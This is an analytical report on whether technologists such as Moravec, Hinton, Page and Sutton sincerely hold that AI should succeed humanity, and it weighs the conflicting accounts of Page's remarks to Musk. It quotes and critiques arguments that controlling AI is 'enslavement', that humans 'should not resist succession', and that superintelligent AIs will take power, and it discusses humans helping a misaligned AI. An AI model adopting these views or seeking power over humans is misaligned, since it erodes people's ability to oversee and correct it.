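# Do tech leaders mean it when they say AI should succeed humanity? Sincerity, provocation and misreporting

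## What a successionist remark is, and four questions to ask of one

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. In recent years journalists and other technologists have attributed this view to several well-known people in the industry. In one much-retold story, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued for succession openly, in prepared talks. A successionist remark is any statement that expresses the view, or that somebody reports as expressing it, whatever the speaker meant. The category is deliberately wide and includes lectures, jokes and rumours.

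The definition covers any remark that AI should take over the leading role from people, whether or not people survive. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an essay on the mood among San Francisco's AI developers, distinguishes the few who would welcome human extinction from a larger number who want people to live on in comfort while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. The second view is called "handoverism". The two views are close, since both give machines the leading role, but a speaker who says AI ought to be in charge does not necessarily want people dead.

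Some of the concern about successionist remarks is distaste, and the rest is practical. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers and the public did not intend and would reject, might get further with human helpers, and a person who thinks machines ought to inherit the world seems at first sight like a possible helper. Collaboration means knowingly helping a misaligned AI against human interests, and a person's collaboration risk is the chance that they would do so given the opportunity. A person can hold the successionist view without being willing to collaborate, so a claim that they would needs its own evidence.

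### A view that people have held in earnest

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, meant it when he said that AI should succeed humanity. The idea was older. Playboy's *Machina Ex Deux* (1961) contains the sentence "The tool we have invented is our successor", and it already describes the machine that overthrows its maker as a tired cliché, with a history going back through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) added a date for the succession and an argument for not minding it.

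Moravec arrived at the date by a rough calculation. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), he put the capacity of the human brain at 10 trillion operations a second, charted how much computation a dollar had bought since people did sums by hand, and extended the curve using Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of chips doubles at a regular pace. The curve reached the brain's capacity in about 2028. After that, he thought, machines would improve themselves and people would fall behind permanently. In passages from his book collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, the human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and Moravec tells the reader that this is "not oblivion".

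Moravec kept making such remarks. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds", and Infobae reports that on the publicity tour he said the most exalted role he could imagine for humanity was to create offspring that surpass us. When Dan Kagan-Kans of *New York* magazine interviewed him in 2026, Moravec was 77, ill, and living in a retirement community in Pennsylvania. He thought his forecast was more or less on track and said that people would have to make way. In 虎嗅网's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, he treats the replacement as an ordinary change of generations and not a sin, though he allows that it could end in an Oedipal conflict.

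Moravec's critics took him at his word. A 1995 *Wired* article by Charles Platt, excerpted in Elon University's database of old predictions about technology, gathered some of their reactions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, opens with a passage from the book and is subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct". In 2026, Moravec still remembered a debate in which Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity, and he answered that no species lasts forever.

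This roboticist held the view for 38 years, expressed it to both admirers and opponents, and still held it when he had left the company he co-founded and had no book to sell. His consistency shows that such remarks are not always a pose, though it doesn't show whether a particular executive meant a particular remark at a party.

### Forecast, acceptance, preference, intention

Moravec also made claims of several kinds, and it is easy to run them together. The opening sentence of *Mind Children*, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in its 1988 review, predicts only that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years. Praise for humanity's "exalted role" is a claim of another order. Remarks about succession come in four strengths:

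- forecast: AI will replace us;
- acceptance: that would be tolerable;
- preference: that would be good;
- intention: I would help it happen.

Each of the four involves more commitment than the one before, but a later one can apply to a speaker without the earlier ones. Someone may prefer a future of machines yet doubt that it will ever come, or may help bring about something he deplores because he is frightened or well paid.

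Suppose an engineer at a colleague's farewell party watches a demonstration on somebody's laptop and says, "In the end it will be theirs, not ours." She could mean this in four ways. It could be a forecast, and one she may dread. She could be expressing acceptance, having thought about the prospect and found that she can live with it. She could be expressing a preference, because she believes that better minds deserve the world more than we do. Or she could be telling a friend what she would do, which is leave a door open if an AI system ever needed somebody to. A recording of the party would establish her words but not which of these she meant. Her next sentence, her tone, or what she said on the subject last year might show that. A reporter with room for one line would print the same quotation in all four cases.

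Real speakers sometimes make clear whether they want succession or only accept it. Siegel (2015), in *Ex Machina's Director on why A.I. is humanity's last hope*, quoted the film's director, Alex Garland, who expected AIs to outlive us and added, "That's not problematic, it's desirable." This is an explicit preference, but it rests on his belief that humans will die out on this planet in any case, so the alternative he has in mind is a world with nobody in it. An AI developer whom Teslo quotes without naming expected AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He said "It's not my preferred outcome" but called it much better than everyone dying, so he accepts the prospect as the less bad of two outcomes.

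Loose definitions blur the difference further. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 blog post, describes successionist ideologies as presenting the replacement of humanity as some combination of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". The post treats inevitability as a comfort, a reason to stop worrying, and it can work that way. But on its own, the claim that replacement is inevitable is a forecast, and many people who make it are horrified by the prospect.

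### Hinton's "passing stage"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, is the clearest case. On 27 October 2023, he told an audience at the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall that his guess was that digital intelligences would take over and become much more intelligent than people ever were, and that humanity was likely "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. He then said, "That's my best guess and I hope I'm wrong" (University of Toronto, 2023).

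Someone who read only Hinton's four words about a passing stage could group him with Moravec. The two men worked a few metres apart at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, as Infobae notes. They reached much the same forecast but differ over whether to welcome it. Three days before the Toronto event, Hinton and 23 other experts called in a paper for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. When asked at the event what students in the field should do, he told them to work on AI safety.

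The same remark had already circulated once that year. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported him as saying in May that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase. Brown herself added "at worst" before the quotation. Quoting only Hinton's words from that sentence omits the judgment that this would be bad, although he made it himself later in the same appearance, when he said that a takeover would be "bad for all of us". His view had not softened by June 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting the industry's present course to produce beings that are not nice to us. He also said there that someone interested in humanity's future might place many bets in the hope of developing "better beings", a phrase that would sound successionist out of context.

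### The four questions

Judging someone's collaboration risk from a remark requires answers to four questions: was it said, what did it claim, was it meant, and does it predict conduct? Each answer matters only if the earlier ones hold. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that the quotation is accurate, 80 per cent sure that, if accurate, it expressed a preference, and 80 per cent sure that, if it did, the speaker was sincere. The observer can then be only 51 per cent sure of all three, before considering what the speaker would do. The numbers are invented, but doubts at each step compound in the same way whatever the figures. If any answer is a firm no, the remark adds almost nothing to what the observer already had reason to think about the person, though that may itself be worrying.

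One question is whether the person actually said it. A line that circulates under Moravec's name describes our extinction by robots as "the best thing we could hope for". The words are Platt's, from his *Wired* article, and Elon University files them as a paraphrase. Quoted directly in the same interview, Moravec denies that robots will mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. He also says "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", which is only a forecast. Platt may well have summed him up fairly, given what Moravec said in 1999, but a reader who treats the phrase as evidence is relying on Platt's paraphrase.

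What did it claim? The answer depends on how strong the claim was, which successor the speaker had in mind, and on what terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, contrasts two futures. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and an art of their own settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept something like the first, provided the machines are conscious, are distinct individuals, care about things such as art and philosophy, and do not take over by force. He doubts that AIs of that kind will appear by default. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a similar answer to Ανδριωτάκης in *Μάρτιν Ρις*, a Greek newspaper interview. He said that robots may well replace us, and that we should welcome this if they can appreciate the universe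 as we do, but that it would be very sad if they cannot. His own view is still open. Quoted without his conditions, either man would sound like a successionist, but a misaligned AI would probably fail to meet them.

Misreading what a remark claims can even reverse what it is evidence of. Hinton is alarmed by what he forecasts, so counting his forecast as a sign of collaboration risk would mean suspecting him for giving a warning.

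Was the remark meant? To answer this, it helps to distinguish settled commitments, provocations and status signalling. A settled commitment is a view that someone holds steadily over time and across audiences, and would make some sacrifice to act on. A vegetarian who has refused meat for twenty years, even at her grandmother's table, has one. A provocation is a statement worded to shock or to start an argument, which the speaker may or may not believe, such as a dinner guest's announcement that weddings should be illegal. Status signalling is saying something mainly to show membership or standing in a group, as when a student claims to love a difficult novelist because everyone else in the seminar does, but has never finished one of the books.

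Two more terms, from economics, concern what a listener can learn from a remark. Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker, such as "we must have lunch sometime". It may be sincere, but an insincere person would say it just as readily. A costly signal is an act or statement that carries a heavy penalty for someone insincere. A maker of shoddy washing machines cannot afford to give a ten-year guarantee, so a buyer learns more from the guarantee than from the advertisement. Whether a successionist remark is cheap talk depends a good deal on the audience. Among friends who already agree, the speaker risks nothing and may get a laugh. Moravec published under his own name and drew comparisons with Hitler's book. That is a real penalty, though notoriety can also help an author. If a remark was a provocation or a bid for standing, an observer learns something about the speaker's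 taste for argument or choice of company, but very little about what he wants for humanity.

Does it predict conduct? A remark can pass the other three tests and fail this one. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, wrote that humanity would have produced, depending on one's point of view, "a worthy successor". But he also described at length how to keep that successor in check. Robots on Earth would have no vote. Human voters would tax the robot companies to pay everyone a pension, and would require the companies' software to have inbuilt laws, elaborating on Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots. Moravec foresaw that accident or malice might still produce a rogue machine with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals", which is close to what people now mean by a misaligned AI. He wanted "police" clauses that would oblige the law-abiding machines to suppress it, by force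 if necessary. Intelligences that wished to grow without limit would have to do so in space, where he thought humans who stayed on Earth too long before joining in might routinely be absorbed by something larger. Moravec was sincere about succession, yet he planned to defeat the kind of system that a collaborator would help.

By 2026 Moravec still believed in succession, as he had since 1988, but he had lost confidence in the safeguards. He told Kagan-Kans that the neural networks of the day already slipped their restrictions, and that he no longer expected restraint to work very well. He advised making way instead, and described himself as a spectator.

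## Secondhand accounts: what Larry Page is said to have told Elon Musk

Larry Page's reputation as a successionist rests on what other people report that he said to Elon Musk, chiefly during an argument at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Readers can check quotations from Moravec in his books, but Page has left no recording or text of these remarks. Several people have told the story since 2017, and their accounts partly agree. The most alarming sentence appears only in the latest account.

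### Five tellings

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gave the earliest detailed account. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, writes that he ran into Page on 18 July 2015 at a party hosted by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. He and Page had dinner together with their wives and discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. Later, "after cocktails", Page and Musk began a debate about AI that went on into the small hours in front of a growing circle of guests.

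According to Tegmark, Page saw digital life as the next stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and thought this stage both natural and desirable. He argued that things would almost certainly turn out well as long as people left digital minds free and did not try to stop or "enslave" them. Page also thought that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. At times Page called him "specieist", meaning that he looked down on some life forms just because they ran on silicon.

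Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, places the quarrel two years earlier, at a birthday party in Napa in 2013, in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an extract from the biography published in TIME. In this account, Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. When Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, Page asked why a machine's consciousness would not be just as valuable, and called him a "specist". Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

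In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the evening for the New York Times. They interviewed more than 80 people for the article, two of whom had been at the party. In their version, the argument took place in July 2015, on the first night of a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page, frustrated, insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and finally called Musk a "specieist".

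Musk told the story himself in 2023. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes two of his television interviews. In April he told Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him late at night about AI safety, and that Page wanted digital superintelligence as soon as possible. In May he told CNBC that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger. In November he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Page "did not care about AI safety, or at least at the time he didn't", and that Page had once called him a speciesist for being pro-human. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that interview.

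In April 2026, Musk told the story under oath in a federal court in Oakland, where he was suing OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune report on Musk's first day as a witness, dates the exchange to a meeting in 2015.

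| Account | Year | Access to the event | Interest | Date given | Words attributed to Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2017 | Guest; had dinner with Page that evening | Founder of an AI-safety institute; Musk had pledged to fund its research programme | 18 July 2015 | "Specieist"; in paraphrase, digital life is natural and desirable and will almost certainly turn out well |
| Isaacson | 2023 | Long interviews with Musk, years later | Musk's biographer | 2013 | "Specist"; in paraphrase, why would it matter if machines surpassed us? |
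| Metz and colleagues | 2023 | Two unnamed guests among the interviewees | Reporters; the guests' interests are unknown | July 2015 | "Specieist"; in paraphrase, intelligences will compete and the best will win |
| Musk's interviews, in Thier and Mollman | 2023 | Took part in the conversations | Founder of a rival AI company | None; late-night talks at Page's house | "Speciesist"; otherwise Musk's own description of Page's attitude |
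| Musk's testimony, in Reuters and Roytburg | 2026 | The same, now under oath | Plaintiff and owner of a rival AI company | 2015 | "Speciesist"; human extinction "would be fine" if AI survives |

### What the versions share

All five accounts include the insult, in three spellings, and in all of them Page takes the side of digital minds. Their agreement may not be strong corroboration, because everything in print may go back to Tegmark and Musk. In his extract, Isaacson names no source for the exchange and narrates it from Musk's side. The Times reporters do not identify the two guests they cite, one of whom could be Tegmark. They also describe Page's vision as a "digital utopia", which is close to Tegmark's own label for it, "digital utopianism".

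Even so, Page very probably used the word. Tegmark heard it and published it in 2017, when Page was still one of the most powerful men in the industry and could easily have objected. The interviews came six years later, in 2023. Tegmark leaned towards Musk, who had pledged money for his institute's research six months before the party and later recommended the book in a blurb that is still on Penguin Random House's page for *Life 3.0*. But he also liked Page, whom he found thoughtful and soft-spoken, and he counted digital utopianism among three schools of thought that deserve to be taken seriously. His account doesn't read like an attempt to embarrass anyone.

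The term "speciesism" comes from arguments about animals, where it means giving a creature's interests less weight because of its species. Someone who applies it to AI is saying that a digital mind should not count for less merely because it is digital. It does not follow that humans should count for less or be replaced.

Page's larger claim, as Tegmark reports it, is successionist on any reading, because he called the change desirable. On the previous section's scale, he combined a forecast with a preference, but he preferred a future that he expected to be good. Musk repeatedly asked why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy what we value, which makes sense only if Page was sure. So on this account the two men disagreed at least partly about a factual question, how free digital minds would behave. An optimist who is dangerously wrong about that and gets his way may do as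 much harm as someone who accepts the harm, but he hasn't accepted it himself.

The accounts don't settle whether Page's preference had conditions. Scott Alexander could accept successors only if they were conscious, among other things. In Isaacson's version Page seems to share that requirement, since he asks why consciousness would be worth less if a machine had it. But at dinner with Tegmark he called the issue of consciousness a red herring. He may have meant that unconscious successors would do just as well, or that consciousness has no bearing on what AI will do, which is Tegmark's own view later in the same chapter. Only the Times mentions a merger of humans and machines. If people merge with their successors, it is unclear that anything has replaced them. Musk could hardly object to a merger, since, as Roytburg notes, he told the court that the aim of Neuralink, his brain-implant company,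 was "AI-human symbiosis".

### "That would be fine"

The sentence about extinction is a much stronger remark. In it, Page assumes for the sake of the question that AI kills everybody, and he accepts that result, so optimism about how machines will behave can't soften the remark. If he said it and meant it, he and Musk disagreed about values and not only about facts.

The claim that Page is content with human extinction is not in Tegmark's account, the Times article or any of the 2023 interviews that Thier and Mollman quote. Musk could easily have made it to Fridman when he was explaining why he had helped found OpenAI and why Page alarmed him. He recalled asking Page which team he was on, but the worst he said of him was that he did not care about safety. Musk's complaint was milder still in Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, *Elon Musk*, which reported his fear that Page might be building a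 fleet of AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind. Thier adds that in Vance's account Page would be doing so naively. Over eleven years, Musk has gone from describing Page as naive to describing him as careless about safety, and then as content with human extinction.

There are at least three possible explanations for this. Page may have said it, and Musk may have kept the worst part back until a lawyer questioned him, because he still hoped for a reconciliation. In the Fridman interview he said he would like to be friends with Page again. Or Musk may have made the story more damning for the trial. Or he may have misremembered the conversation in good faith. Musk asked about destruction, and Page answered with evolution and the equal worth of digital minds. Someone already horrified by that answer could easily come to remember it as a yes.

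Tegmark's silence is some evidence against the line, but how much depends on where Page is supposed to have said it. If it was at the party, Tegmark was among the listeners, and it would be odd for him to leave the most striking sentence of the night out of the book he was writing about whether AI might destroy us, although he could have done so out of courtesy. The Times left it out too, though two guests talked to its reporters. But Reuters attributes Musk's testimony to "discussions" with Page, in the plural, and Musk has always said that the two of them talked about AI late at night at Page's house. If the exchange took place there, only Musk and Page know what was said.

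### The date and the setting

The accounts also disagree about when the party took place, but 2015 is much better supported than 2013. Tegmark and the *Times* both date it to 2015, Tegmark by the exact day and the *Times* by the birthday. Rivlin (2025), in *AI Valley*, also places a bitter argument between the two men in the summer of that year. Isaacson gives 2013, and several news reports copied that date from him.

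The year of the quarrel affects its role in the story. Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to learn at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy the AI company DeepMind, which makes the quarrel the reason he tried to stop the sale. If the quarrel happened in July 2015, the sale had gone through more than a year earlier, and Musk already had a grievance when they argued. There may also have been two quarrels. Isaacson says that Musk raised the subject with Page almost obsessively, so he may well have heard the same insult twice. That would be stronger evidence that Page held the view consistently, though Musk would be the only witness to the other quarrel.

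More than 30 people were at the party, and some drew closer to listen. Page, whose vocal cords had troubled him for over a decade, was whispering outdoors, so those farther away may have heard only part of what he said. It was late and the guests had been drinking, and friends arguing at one in the morning often defend a position more strongly than they would the next day. According to Metz and colleagues, many in the crowd seemed "gobsmacked, if amused" as they went to bed, and thought of the argument as another of the esoteric debates that break out at Silicon Valley parties.

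But Tegmark's account also suggests that Page was saying what he thought, more than trying to provoke people or gain status. Page seemed to him to be outnumbered, defending an unpopular view against his host while most of the guests apparently sided with the host. Tegmark also describes him arguing passionately and at length. However, the view Page was defending was the one Tegmark describes, in which digital life turns out well.

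### How the words change in retelling

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls the Page anecdote "oft-told", and some retellings have introduced small mistakes. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, refers to "a 2017 conversation", but 2017 is the year of Tegmark's book. According to Musk, he and Page had by then not spoken since 2015, when he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* explains "specist" as someone who favours humans over other mammals, although the argument was about AI.

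Other retellings change the view attributed to Page. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Tegmark's summary accurately, though as if the words were Page's own. It then attributes to Page the view that the best thing to do is build our digital successors "and then step aside", so that they can establish a world that has marginalised or perhaps eliminated biological life. In Tegmark's account, Page wants people to leave digital minds free, but does not say that people should make way for them. The essay's claim may be an inference that the first would lead to the second, which it might, but a reader would take it for Page's own opinion.

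Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* says that Page has "reportedly argued" that efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness are "sentimental nonsense". The phrase comes from Isaacson, who writes in his own voice, after Musk's speech about the flicker of light, that "Page considered that sentimental nonsense". This is the biographer's description of what Page thought, probably based on Musk's account, but Jacobin presents it as something Page said. Jacobin also changes what Page was dismissing, from Musk's rhetoric about consciousness to attempts to keep people alive.

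Even a careful reporter can change the meaning of a quotation with one word. Musk told Carlson that Page wanted a digital superintelligence, "basically" a digital god, as soon as possible. Thier quotes the phrase as "basically [become] a digital god", which makes it sound as if Page hoped to become a god himself. Roytburg's court report explains "specieist" as someone who favours humans over "the digital life-forms of the future". That explanation matches the Times article of 2023 almost word for word, so a reader could mistake it for Musk's testimony. Musk's own explanation in court was that he cared about humans more than AI.

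In the chapter that describes the party, Tegmark warns that people who know each other's positions only from quotations in the media are likely to overestimate how far they disagree. Where retellings of his own story alter Page's opinions, the changes mostly make them harsher.

### Musk as a witness

Musk had a stake in the story well before he sued Altman and OpenAI. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. He founded OpenAI to compete with Google, and by his account Page ended their friendship over the hiring of Sutskever. In 2023 he founded another competitor, xAI, which by the time of the trial belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX. *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (Lyn, 2026) reports that SpaceX was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from his post and to make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft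 give up as much as $134 billion, which would go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him.

The Page story supported Musk's case. Musk claimed that he had given money to a charity and that its managers had then turned it into a business. The charitable purpose is easier to believe if OpenAI was founded in response to a Google chief who didn't care whether humanity survived, so the argument gets stronger the worse Page sounds. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist, and immediately added that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit.

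Musk had told CNBC much the same about creating the opposite of Google in May 2023, before he filed the suit, so his lawyers did not invent the origin story. But the story has become simpler since then. In the Carlson interview, he traced OpenAI to his close friendship with Page and their late-night talks about safety, while the version told in court traced it to a single insult.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours arguing that Musk wanted to profit from AI at least as much as the people he was suing, and implied that Musk's fears grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge. Musk had also said that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Axios does not report a similar question about Musk's account of Page. Tegmark had also reported the insult, but nobody except Musk has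 publicly reported the remark about extinction.

It also counts in Musk's favour that he spoke under oath, in a case where a provable lie could have seriously harmed him. He has long been afraid of AI, and Altman, whom Musk was by then attacking, told an interviewer in 2023 that he thought Musk "does really care", as Isaacson records. Isaacson spent roughly two years in Musk's company, as he confirmed at the Economic Club, and told Apple News that Musk had no control over the book. These are reasons to trust his portrait of Musk, but they do little to confirm a conversation that took place long before he arrived. Musk's fear, even if sincere, doesn't make his memory accurate either, and may well bias it.

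The trial did not test Musk's memory of Page either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Associated Press' *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the verdict as "essentially on a technicality" and reports that the judge had made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers.

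Savitt, the winning lawyer, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's account of the company's origins not credible. But Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) points out that the jurors never reached the merits, so this is his own interpretation of a verdict about a deadline. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, but an appeal on that issue is unlikely to produce a ruling on what Page said. A separate suit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, failed four weeks later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. That suit did not concern Page, but it shows how much of Musk's quarrel with OpenAI was by then a fight between competitors.

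### Page's side

Page has not given his own version, and none of these accounts quotes him on the argument, from that night or later. The Associated Press says the trial's witnesses included Musk, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and many others. No report of the trial mentions testimony or a deposition from Page. He was not a party to the case, and a wealthy man with lawyers has many reasons not to discuss an old quarrel, so his silence is weak evidence for or against these accounts.

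In 2014, about a year before the party, Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose at a TED event that he would rather leave his money to Musk than to charity. "He wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity", Page explained, and he called this a worthy goal, as Thier recounts. Someone who thinks that humanity's disappearance would be fine has no obvious reason to admire a plan to prevent it. The remark is firsthand, but it was also a compliment to a friend in front of an audience, so it may have been kind rather than sincere. Page might also have held both views, changed his mind, or thought of a colony on Mars as a stopgap until digital life could travel further. The 2014 remark makes the sentence in the testimony somewhat less likely, without ruling it out.

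Tegmark's account contains a similar hint. In it, Page feared a military takeover of AI, which he thought would violate Google's motto at the time, "Don't be evil". So he could imagine AI going wrong and cared whether it did, though his fear was about what people would do with it.

### Which of the four questions the accounts answer

Page very probably did call Musk a speciesist and warmly defend digital life. The only evidence for the remark about extinction is Musk's testimony about a former friend, given some eleven years later in support of his own lawsuit. That testimony does not prove that Page would accept human extinction, even though the other two remarks are well supported.

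Page thought that digital life was the next step and a good one. That is a preference, so he counts as a successionist in this report's sense. The accounts differ on whether he expected people to live alongside their successors, merge with them or vanish, and Tegmark, who gives the best account, doesn't say.

It also seems likely that Page meant what Tegmark heard, given how long he argued and how little support he had. It is harder to say whether this was a settled commitment, because the only evidence that he held the view on other occasions comes from Musk. It is uncertain both whether Page made the extinction remark, or something close to it, and, if he did, whether it was his considered view or a position he had argued himself into. If each has even odds, the chance that he held that view is about one in four on this evidence. Both figures are guesses, but a recording could resolve only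 the first doubt.

The accounts contain almost nothing about Page's conduct. Nobody reports that he offered to help a machine against people, or that anyone asked him to. The nearest thing is his objection to stopping or "enslaving" digital minds. Someone who regards control as enslavement might oppose safeguards that others think essential, or be slow to believe that a particular system had gone wrong. Either could do great harm if that person had the power to decide. But they would be acting out of trust in the machine, unlike a collaborator, who knows it is working against people and helps anyway.

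## Prepared talks and interviews: Richard Sutton's repeated case for succession

Richard Sutton has argued for succession in his own slides, lectures and interviews for more than ten years, so his views can be checked directly, while the evidence for Page's depends on a party guest's memory. Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and finding out which ones bring a reward. He and his collaborator Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for that work. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which many AI researchers know, he argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

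### The record since 2015

Sutton had formed most of his view by about 2015, when he gave a talk called *Creating Human-level AI*. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the AI-safety organisation that Tegmark co-founded. Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at about 90 per cent and expected it to lead to beings "inevitably much more powerful than our current selves". Under the heading "The enslavement problem", he asked how people could avoid enslaving AIs and remarked that "many here are trying to make slavery work", presumably meaning safety researchers in the room. He predicted that "conventional humans will be less important" and advised his listeners to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

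Jacobin quotes a blunter passage from a 2015 talk. Sutton asked people to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, then asked whether it would really matter if another kind of intelligence came after ours. The slides contain nothing like this, so he may have improvised it or said it on another occasion.

He returned to the subject in lectures over the next few years. According to UBC Computer Science's *The Future of AI* (2016), the abstract of a Vancouver lecture, he thought artificial superintelligences were not imminent but might well appear within our lifetimes. In a 2022 keynote for the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific adviser, he set the goal of understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings, as Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports.

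In 2023 Sutton spoke at a University of Toronto conference. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat's account for the institute that organised it, he said that some AIs might deserve treatment as citizens rather than tools, and that if people tried to hold them in an inferior position they might eventually assert themselves as our "successors". He exempted systems such as self-driving cars. In July of that year he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He later told Jacobin, for an article published in 2024, "Biological extinction, that's not the point", and said that human understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

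Sutton's audiences grew after he won the Turing Award. In 2025 he gave keynotes in Edmonton in May, Singapore in June and Shanghai in September, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about succession that September. The Wall Street Journal quoted him in its October essay on people who are cheerful about AI succeeding humanity. His episode in a series of interviews about what would make a worthy successor to humanity was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed.

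### Why he thinks succession is inevitable

Sutton gave the fullest version of his argument to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
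4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton argued that nobody can halt AI research because people don't agree, and that the research will produce a superintelligence that will gain power through its intelligence. He concluded that succession to AI or to humans augmented by it is "sort of inevitable". Patel accepted every step of the argument, so the interview did not test it.

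Sutton is right that people disagree about how to run the world, but they may not need to agree on that to stop a particular technology. Governments that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton wrote in 2015 that "there is too much value, too many independent actors" for anyone to forbid or control superhuman AI. AI is certainly worth more than refrigerants, which is a good reason to think stopping it would be hard. But Sutton does not always talk as if it were impossible. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told his Singapore audience that "We just have to resist the calls for centralised control". There would be little need to resist something that could not happen. He might answer that even a failed attempt at control would do damage, since he also warned of authorities that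 abuse their power or get in the way of people's lives. That is a reason to oppose central control, but it does not make succession inevitable.

Few people in the field would dispute that research will eventually reach human-level intelligence and go beyond it. In 2015 Sutton allowed a 10 per cent chance that it never would, mainly because we might destroy ourselves first. By 2025 he was calling all four claims "clear and sure to happen", and nothing he said to Patel explains why he no longer allowed for that chance.

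Sutton's claim that power goes to the most intelligent matters most and has the least support. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Resources help with most goals, so something very good at achieving goals will tend to collect them. But computation is only one part of that ability. Property, legal rights and armies matter too, and a brilliant system without them gets power only if people hand it over or the system takes it. Sutton thinks people should be ready to share power with such systems, so his prediction depends partly on a choice he is also urging people to make.

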